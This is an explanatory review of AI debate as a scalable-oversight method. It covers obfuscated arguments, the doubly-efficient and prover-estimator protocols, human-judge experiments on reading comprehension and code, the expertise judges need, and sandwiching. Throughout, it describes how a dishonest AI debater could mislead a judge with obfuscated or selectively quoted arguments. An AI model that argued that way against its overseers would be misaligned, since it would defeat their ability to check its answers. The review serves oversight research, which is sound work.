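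The judge can't reject every long argument either. Suppose the dam will hold and all 1,000 of Alice's statements are true. A dishonest Bob can say exactly what the honest Bob said before, that each statement is 99.9% likely to be true but there is a mistake somewhere. The judge hears the same two speeches in both cases, so siding with Bob means rejecting the sound argument, and siding with Alice means accepting the false one.

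Sound arguments about fairly simple questions can also be long. When the researchers laid out honest arguments for two of the physics answers, each had around 30 claims with less than half of it written down. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, and the researchers thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

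### Whether obfuscated arguments look different

Some arguments have a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and the honest debater can present this test with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater can argue that the number is prime by picking some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which one could also factor the number, and no fast way to do that on an ordinary computer is publicly known.

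Here a judge might notice that one side is relying on a much harder problem than the other. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, but they found no such sign in the physics arguments. They had hoped that a false argument might stand out because it differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But honest experts also have to give arguments that differ from their original reasoning. An expert may solve a problem with shortcuts learned from hundreds of similar ones, then have to justify the answer to a layperson in small steps that played no part in finding it. For the same reason, an expert may sense that an argument is contrived but be unable to show the judge why.

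It is unclear how common the problem is. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. But they published examples rather than a success rate, and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. A model might also be better than a person at finding flaws, or at hiding them.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to expose a flaw in it, either because the argument is short enough to check or because it is robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. With debaters of realistic computing power, debate would let the judge answer only questions in the complexity class MA, rather than all those in PSPACE. MA contains the questions whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with the help of some randomness. A safety case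 based on debate would need a way around this limit, and theorists have proposed two. One makes the debater write everything out, and the other relies on the argument's robustness.

### Doubly-efficient debate: writing everything out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took the first route in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only modest computing power. If a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. The dishonest debater is more likely to lose even with unlimited computing power.

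The protocol achieves this with the cross-examination rules. Alice writes out every step, each of which a person must be able to judge, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes. In the dam example, Alice could no longer just assert that the clay is strong enough. She would have to give the measurements and reasoning that a careful reader would need to tell whether it is, and Bob could then check them too. She also couldn't assert that a huge number has no factor below X, because writing out all the divisions would take far too long.

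Bob can do this only if he can predict what people would say about each step. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle that the debaters and the judge can all consult. The debaters do so by predicting the answer from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks people directly. The simplest version of the protocol assumes that the same question always gets the same answer.

A second version allows for questions on which people disagree. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which studies those are takes judgement. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

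Small errors in these estimates can accumulate. If a review involves 1,000 such judgements, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in each could, in the worst case, reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*², however long the argument is.

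With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step requires roughly 20 million human judgements even when *K* = 1. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a practical system could presumably accept much rougher estimates.

The theorem also covers cases where human judges disagree at random, but not cases where they make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate could still work if human judgement is consistently wrong on some questions.

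The main drawback is how much Alice has to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that an argument that is short for an AI may become far too long once every step has to make sense to a person. If the number of steps were squared, for example, 10,000 steps of a model's own reasoning would become 100 million for Alice to write out. The debaters could avoid this by breaking the short version into parts and expanding only the part in dispute, but that brings obfuscated arguments back.

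### Prover-estimator debate: giving the doubter probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the debate short by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks her case into a few subclaims.
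3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue. She says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice's initial reward depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate. She then gains by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In the middle rounds, the protocol compares his probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human verdict. Bob gains whatever Alice loses.

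Bob assigns probabilities so that he can say one of Alice's subclaims is false without knowing which. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, all necessary to her conclusion, and exactly one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He also says that exactly one must be false, so the chance that all ten are true is zero, which agrees with his view that Alice's conclusion is wrong.

To win anything more, Alice now has to show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. Suppose she says that his 90% for a subclaim is too low, and a person then judges the subclaim. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1 (1 − 0.9). One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says "too high" instead, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. She doesn't know where the error is any more than Bob does, so her obfuscation gains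 her nothing. She has also given up the initial reward for agreeing with him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare judging such arguments to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a large program can often still say which parts are likely to have one and ask for tests. An honest programmer can supply enough tests to make a convincing case, even if no single test is conclusive. A dishonest programmer whose code fails in a way nobody can locate has no good answer to the reviewer's general doubt.

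The paper proves that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining much by lying, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. But the proof does not provide a way to find it, because it constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which may be unavailable. Real training would have to find a good strategy for Bob some other way. The paper suggests updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

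The bound on Bob's computing power also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can make only a few per round.

### True arguments that lose

Bob can use the same speech against a sound argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains 0.1 whichever she picks. But Bob has moved the probability of her conclusion from 1 to 0 without misstating any subclaim's probability by more than 0.1.

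The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and each has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes can be as high as 1, so ρ is 10.

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence is more stable. Suppose seven of ten studies found that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies did. Bob now has to cast doubt on two of the seven to overturn the majority. If he spreads that doubt evenly, he gives each of the seven a 2/7 chance (about 29%) of being wrong. So ρ is 3.5, and Alice can win much more by challenging any one of his estimates. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example, two-thirds of the studies support the drug and ρ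 is 4, however many studies there are.

Every argument is stable for some ρ no larger than its number of subclaims, but training takes fewer debates when ρ is small. The number of debates needed for honest answers to stand out from lies in the rewards grows like ρ raised to the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is about 43 debates when ρ is 3.5 and 1,000 when it is 10, ignoring constant factors. Challenging a random subclaim would also take about 1,000 debates if each round had ten subclaims, so the protocol is no better than random choice for a chain of ten necessary claims.

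Arguments therefore fail the condition when a small doubt about each part can undermine the whole argument. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, since one false lemma can ruin a proof with hundreds of correct ones. Alice's argument about the dam also fails the condition, whether or not the dam holds. An honest Alice needs only one stable way of breaking up the question, so she can avoid the unstable ones. If she knows only unstable ones, she loses even though she is right and both debaters know it.

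Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol may reject a right answer when the argument for it is unstable. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they think people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. In training, rejecting a right answer is also safer than accepting a wrong one. They suggest that debaters might prove their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on messier evidence.

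The first preprint, whose main theorem contained an error, defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one subclaim is given the others). The July 2026 version instead uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

The result has two further limits. Alice has to know the correct answers to the subclaims she relies on, so the result doesn't help an expert who is right by intuition but can't answer the smaller questions. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, which suits training but doesn't give someone reading a single debate a reliable verdict. The theory does predict the reward Alice should get if training has succeeded, so a persistently low reward would be a warning that it has not.

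### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. According to gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject. The listener held a hand high or low to show how strongly he disagreed.

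Yudkowsky began by saying that today's institutions, and any similar ones, could not manage superalignment, which means aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Irving strongly disagreed.

A better protocol would not by itself answer a doubt about institutions, because somebody would still have to train Bob properly, notice if Alice's rewards stayed too low, and be willing to stop. Irving's disagreement doesn't come from thinking there is plenty of time, since Irving said in an interview for 80,000 Hours that the right moment to slow AI development down was "now". When Reed, the interviewer, asked how the leading companies plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, Irving described a mixture of character training, some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring, which would make debate one of several safeguards.

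Irving has also argued that scalable oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If so, the absence of such arguments from those experiments is only weak evidence that trained debaters would not use them. He hopes for more experiments with people and for question sets designed to provoke the problem.

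## Whether human judges decide better and faster with debate

Between 2022 and 2024, four papers tested whether people answer questions about a short story more accurately after reading a debate. Two found no gain, and two found that debate between skilled debaters beat consultancy by ten percentage points. The papers differ in how much of the story the judge could see and in what the researchers compared debate with, and the choice of comparison alone can create or remove a gain.

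### What counts as a gain

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Over 100 questions of ordinary consultancy, the consultant argues for about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The judge accepts 45 of the right answers and rejects 30 of the wrong ones, for 75 correct verdicts. If the same judge gets 84 right after debates, accuracy is nine percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy.

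Suppose the consultant in open consultancy chooses the right answer 90 times in 100. The judge accepts 81 of those answers and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, for 87 correct verdicts. That is three more than with debate, although the judge is no better than before at catching a false answer. The two methods would tie if the consultant were right 80 times in 100. So debate's lead depends partly on how often the model would choose the right answer on its own.

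None of the four papers tested open consultancy with human judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested it with AI judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every type of task, but one of the researchers later conceded that open debate had been somewhat less accurate than open consultancy. They had not tested a version in which both debaters freely choose which answer to defend, which might be a fairer comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also argues for more rigorous baselines, and found that it was difficult to help human judges who already have the output of an AI system known to be right most of the time.

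In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer chosen by coin flip. The gap was the same on easy and hard questions. When the judge instead read two consultants' cases side by side, debate's lead shrank to 0.3 points on the easy questions (82.5% against 82.2%) and 3.7 points on the hard ones (65.7% against 62.0%). Most of the nine points therefore came from hearing both sides, and rebuttal added little except on hard questions.

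Direct answering, where the judge decides alone, avoids the coin flip, but debate can easily beat it when the judge can't see the story, since almost any relevant quotation should help. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when there was no such text. Researchers can also ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and count how many wrong answers the debate corrected.

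### Judges who could search the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is a hard test of debate, because the judges could look for the answer themselves. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question.

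Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments, each defending one answer with one to three quotations. Writers earned ten cents whenever a judge chose a right answer they had defended and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story. They saw only the story on some questions, the story and quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest.

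Quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not help. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that misled hurried readers and that careful readers found the most tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

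Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither side answered the other. Also, 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the beginning or had given up on them after finding them misleading.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a rebuttal to each of the existing arguments. Ten writers wrote the rebuttals, and sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right on 72.2% of questions after both rounds, compared with 74.8% when they had only the story and the quotations. When they had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, they were right on 64.7% with arguments and 66.7% without, and the share of wrong answers was almost the same (13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without).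 The differences between judging with and without arguments were not statistically significant.

Debate may not help readers at all, but these judges had a good alternative to listening to the debaters because they could spend that time searching the story.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael and colleagues, from the same New York University group, removed that alternative by showing their judges only quotations. Nineteen people, most of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. The debaters never knew which speech would be last, so anyone who lied had to expect a reply.

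Human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The judges began nine out of ten of these debates with odds close to 50-50, so they learned a good deal from the debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, was a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because they caught it in clumsy lies. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

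Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters improve, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy less so. Their data support this only weakly, because they compared just two levels of skill, one machine and one human. The mistakes they examined are consistent with the inference, though. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater would have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more successfully.

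They give three possible reasons for finding a gain where Parrish and colleagues had found none. The debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not skim the story. All three changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The ten-point gain is also less certain than it looks. If debate and consultancy were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, or just under 5% after allowing for differences between judges. The researchers introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of people taking part was partly different. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates without a mistake, while the other judges were correct about 79% of the time.

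### More persuasive models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters, where Michael and colleagues had found none. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. The judges were 21 people, chosen from 30 after training, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. With no help, on a separate set of 24 questions, they were right 60% of the time. An AI judge was right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after consultancies and 48% with no help.

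The researchers also ranked 20 AI debaters by how often they convinced an AI judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. Each debater was better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. A smaller test with people partly supported these results, since human judges were less accurate after debates between two weaker models.

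Khan and colleagues note that Michael and colleagues had not tried to make their AI debaters more persuasive, but this can't be the whole explanation. In Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, debate beat consultancy even though the debater was an ordinary GPT-4 model with no selection among drafts, much like the one Michael and colleagues had used. Across all of Khan and colleagues' trials with GPT-4 models, human accuracy after debates was between 86% and 92%. The instructions to the debaters, the choice of questions or the training of the judges may have mattered as much as the selection of persuasive arguments.

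They also found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. That makes judges' questions a less likely reason for Michael and colleagues' gain. The remaining explanations are that the debates were longer and that the judges couldn't see the story. Compared side by side, the results with human judges fit the second explanation best.

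| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge saw of the story | Without debaters | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | All of it, for 90 seconds, plus quotations | 73.3% | Not tested | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | All of it, for up to five minutes, plus quotations | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | About 50%, by guessing | 74% | 84% |
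| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | About 50%, by guessing | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges who could search the story did no better with the debaters' arguments than with the story and quotations alone. Judges who couldn't search it did better than guessing with every kind of help, and whether debate helped them more than consultancy depended on who was arguing and how. The AI debaters in these studies are all old by now, but Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which used a much stronger model and no hidden text, also found that people improved after debate and not after consultancy.

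### What the checked quotations did

In both papers that hid the story, software checked each quotation against the text and marked the genuine ones for the judge. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

They tested how much the quotations mattered by giving an AI judge only the arguments or only the quotations. The judge was less accurate with only the arguments than with both, but in both debate and consultancy it was most accurate with only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done best with quotations and no arguments. The arguments seem to let the dishonest side explain away evidence in the text.

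Khan and colleagues did not repeat this test on people, but 81% of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. It often left out a line from the story that would have settled the question.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. In the one-turn experiment, each extra quotation supporting an answer made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose it. A dishonest consultant can therefore show several real passages and leave out the one that matters. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the missing evidence out of the consultant. When a consultant says there is no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is being honest or hiding it.

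In a debate, each debater can quote passages that the other leaves out. This may be why Michael and colleagues' human debaters needed to show the judge only 3.5% of the story on average, while consultants showed 5.8% and their judges still did worse. If a claim was false, the other debater had a strong incentive to quote the line that disproved it, so the judge had some reason to believe an unrefuted claim even without a supporting quotation.

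### How long the judge takes

Debate Query Complexity measures how many bits a judge reads, not how many minutes of the judge's time an employer pays for. The closest figure to a time saving comes from Michael and colleagues, who found that debates between people took 68% as many rounds as consultancies (2.7 on average, against 4.0). But the two debaters together wrote more per round than the consultant did, 1,319 characters against 1,004. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so the judge had only about 11% less to read.

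Some of the shorter debates also ended too soon. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and then ended the debate immediately.

The judges' scores combined accuracy and length. A judge scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave 50-50 odds at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancies and both GPT-4 formats, which is worse than giving 50-50 odds at the start. The result depends on the size of the penalty, which the researchers chose, and on the logarithm, which makes the score for a confident mistake very low.

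In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, the median judgement took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 seconds with quotations, and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Quotations made the judges faster and more accurate, but adding arguments improved neither speed nor accuracy. The 90-second limit kept all of these times short. In the pilot for their two-turn experiment, which had no time limit until the story appeared, the better judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first round and 56 seconds over the rebuttals, then spent another 117 seconds with the story. Some of them saw only the quotations from each round, so a full debate probably takes longer to read than these medians suggest.

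For debates between AI models, only a rough average of judging time is available. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or a little more than nine minutes each. That average includes debates, consultancies and questions answered without help, so we can't tell from it which was quickest. Three-quarters of the judges surveyed said debates were easier to judge than consultancies, but that doesn't mean they judged debates faster.

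Greater accuracy can also require more of the judges' time. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. At nine minutes each, six verdicts take nearly an hour of human work.

### What the debaters and the preparation cost

When people do the debating, the judge's time is a small part of the total. A researcher on Michael and colleagues' study estimated that each human debate took about two person-hours, over a story that takes about half an hour to read. In the one-turn experiment, a writer needed about an hour per story to produce 14 arguments. Each question needs two arguments, so a decision that took the judge one minute required more than eight minutes of writing.

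AI debaters save most of this time. In Khan and colleagues' interactive debates, the models needed only 30 to 60 seconds to produce each new round. The judge still had to wait for each round, however, and the interaction did not improve accuracy. A judge who reads a finished transcript avoids the wait.

Setting up the system also takes time. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results. Khan and colleagues spent a week training their judges and another week selecting among them, followed by five weeks of trial experiments. Anyone running thousands of debates could spread this setup time across them. Some of the work is needed only for research. Each judge could see just one question per story, because a debate gives away part of the plot, so the experimenters kept needing new stories. In ordinary use, a judge who already knows something about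 the subject is welcome.

### Debate against an expert who simply answers

None of these studies shows that debate saves time compared with having an expert answer the question, who in these experiments would be someone who has read the story. With no time limit, such readers get at least 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right, about the same as Khan and colleagues' human judges after a debate.

For a single question about a story, debate between AI models might save a person some time, because judging the debate takes nine minutes and reading the story takes half an hour. For a dozen questions about the same story, the reading takes two and a half minutes per question, plus the time to answer, so the saving probably disappears. Debates between people take two person-hours per verdict, which is longer than reading the story in either case. These times come from different studies, and one is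 an average over several methods, so they can only suggest where a saving is likely.

Debate is most likely to help with questions that would take an expert days to answer, and where work on one question helps little with the next. The decisive evidence in such a debate might be a proof, a set of measurements or a piece of code instead of a line in a science fiction story, and a judge without the right training may take a long time to understand it, or fail to.

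## When the judge needs expertise

Even when a debate has narrowed to one small claim, that claim can take years of training to assess. A lawsuit might depend on whether one clause of a contract is a "condition" or a "warranty", and someone who has never studied contract law can't tell which it is by reading the clause.

A judge needs enough expertise to settle the claim on which the debate ends, and to notice when a reply doesn't answer an objection. The amount needed depends more on that final claim than on the debate's subject. A debate about surgery may end on a date in a patient's record, which anyone can read. But the debaters choose which claims to dispute, and a dishonest one will steer towards claims the judge can't settle. The judge therefore has to be able to settle the hardest claim on which a dishonest debater can force the debate to end.

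### A dispute about one line of code

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what this short program in the language Python produces when *x* is 8 and *base* is 3:

```
1  def f(x, base):
2      ret = ""
3      while x > 0:
4          ret = str(x % base) + ret
5          x -= base
6      return ret
```

Line 4 divides *x* by *base* and puts the remainder at the front of the result. Line 5 changes *x*. The program repeats both lines while *x* is above zero. Alice says the output is 222, and Bob says it is 22. They agree that line 4 first produces a 2, because 8 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 2. They disagree about the value of *x* after line 5 has run once. Alice says it is 5, and Bob says it is 2.

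Alice is right. The `-=` operator subtracts, so *x* goes from 8 to 5, then 2, then −1, and the program adds a 2 on each of its three passes. Bob would be right if line 5 divided *x* by 3 and dropped the remainder. The program would then convert 8 to base 3, which gives 22, and the name *base* suggests that this was the intent.

| Judge | What this judge can settle | Where this judge gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
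| A programmer | The value of *x* after line 5, and the whole output without any debaters | Nowhere, in a program this short |
| A careful layperson | That 8 − 3 is 5, and whether a debater has contradicted itself | What `-=` means, if the debaters disagree about it |
| A layperson with a search engine | The meaning of `-=` as well | Knowing what to search for, if neither debater has pointed to the symbol |

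If the layperson has no outside source, Bob could invent his own rules for Python and apply them consistently, and nothing in the debate would expose him.

The judge also has to follow the replies. Suppose Alice objects that 8 − 3 is 5, and Bob replies that the program converts numbers into base 3, and that 8 in base 3 is 22. His arithmetic is correct, and he seems to be explaining how the program works as a whole. But he is describing what the program is for, while Alice's objection was about what line 5 does. A programmer would notice that Bob hasn't answered her objection, but a layperson might think he had.

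### Experts arguing before laypeople

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, describes two informal debates at OpenAI. Two experts in theoretical computer science, one of them lying, argued before lay judges. The debaters could quote a little from Wikipedia, but not from any page that answered the question directly.

The first debate was about whether the class P is probably the same as BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with the help of random choices. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix.

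In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued about how fast a quantum computer can determine whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar claimed to have a fast method. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, and argued that one step of the method broke this rule. The liar replied that the computer takes a measurement after each step and rescales the numbers. The honest debater answered that the method broke the rule before the measurement.

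Every judge picked the honest side. A judge can see that the rescaling comes too late without being able to design a quantum algorithm, but one who missed the timing could have taken the rescaling for a good answer. Irving and Askell present the debate as an illustration, not as data. They had allowed questions because of the first failure, so the debate suggests that a judge who can't follow should be able to say so.

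### What the last claim demands

We can sort debates by what the judge has to do at the end.

| The last claim calls for | Example | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation to look up | The patient's record says that the operation began at 9.15 | Access to the source |
| A step to follow | If *x* is 8 and line 5 subtracts 3, *x* becomes 5 | The meaning of the terms, and patience |
| A technical judgement | The surgeon should have stopped when the bleeding started | Training in the field |
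| A weighing of values | Two more years of life are worth this drug's side effects | The facts, and a right to decide |
| A choice between authorities | Two radiologists read the same scan differently | A way to tell whose reading is more reliable |

The first two kinds of claim suit a layperson best, and an honest debater can sometimes turn a harder claim into one of them. To argue that the surgeon should have stopped, for example, the debater can quote a guideline that recommends stopping. But the opponent may reply that the guideline doesn't cover this patient, which is again a matter of technical judgement.

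Debate requires something the judge can check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that both debaters saw but the judge did not. Debate would not help, because either debater could claim "heads" or "tails" equally well.

Expertise does not guarantee good technical judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, people are systematically wrong, sometimes including experts. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. A panel of leading physicists judging a debate about the aether at the time would probably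 have ruled that it existed.

Questions of value need a different kind of judge. A pharmacologist can say how common a side effect is, but the patient has to decide whether it is worth putting up with. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about values to persist even among people with unlimited knowledge and time to think. In those cases they would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or hand the question back to people.

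When experts disagree and the judge can't assess the evidence, the judge has to assess the experts instead. The judge can ask about their track records or whether other specialists agree with them. Debaters can help by exposing a false credential or a conflict of interest. But deciding which expert is more credible doesn't settle the original dispute, since the better-qualified of two radiologists may still have misread the scan.

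### The code debates at New York University

In 2024, a group at New York University gave questions like the one about *f* to people who couldn't program. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies. The judges saw a program, an input and two possible outputs, and had a search box.

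| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model that argued | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | Short, fairly easy programs | Much harder programs |
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Debate did slightly worse, but these numbers are tiny. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large over both pilots would occur by chance about a third of the time. Both wrong verdicts after debates in the first pilot were about the program *f*.

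The judges' comments are more informative than their scores. One judge worked through the computation without needing the debaters. Several others caught a model contradicting itself or talking nonsense. One debater conceded that its own answer was implausible. A consultant wrote that 14 is less than 5. Another consultant had to explain why a program that counts sentences beginning with "I" would count "Hello world", and appealed to the program's "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings".

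A non-programmer can catch mistakes like these, but a better liar would not make them. One judge in the second pilot believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but a competent liar would also have answered consistently.

The judges seldom used the search box, and used it badly when they did. Some searched only for the name of a variable, which reveals nothing about Python because programmers choose those names freely. A layperson can in principle look up what `-=` means, but these judges often couldn't tell which parts of the code were part of Python itself.

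The researchers stopped because they couldn't get the models to lie well. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus often refused to defend the wrong answer or switched to the correct side. It complied more often on harder questions, but there the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. Giving the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps helped only a little.

They don't count the result against debate. They included consultancy partly to check whether a dishonest model could fool these judges, and in the first pilot it fooled none of them, so the judges never faced the problem that debate is meant to solve. For the same reason, a perfect score after debates would have been no evidence for debate.

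Both models are now old, but experimenters still have to work around the training of newer ones. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and made each debater stick to a general stance on the topic, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need non-experts to use an oversight method and experts to mark the results to find out whether the method makes up for missing expertise. They call this design sandwiching, because the model sits between the two groups. The non-experts can't do the task or check the model's work unaided. The model can do the task but may not do what the non-experts want, and the experts can tell whether it has. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains, researchers can measure a method by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision. The code pilots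 had a similar structure, with known outputs in place of the experts.

With this design, researchers can already study a problem they expect to face later, when no human expert can check the answers. Its weakness is that the non-experts may already know some of the answers.

This seems to have affected a 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model before answering difficult questions. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and people did best when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with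 a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

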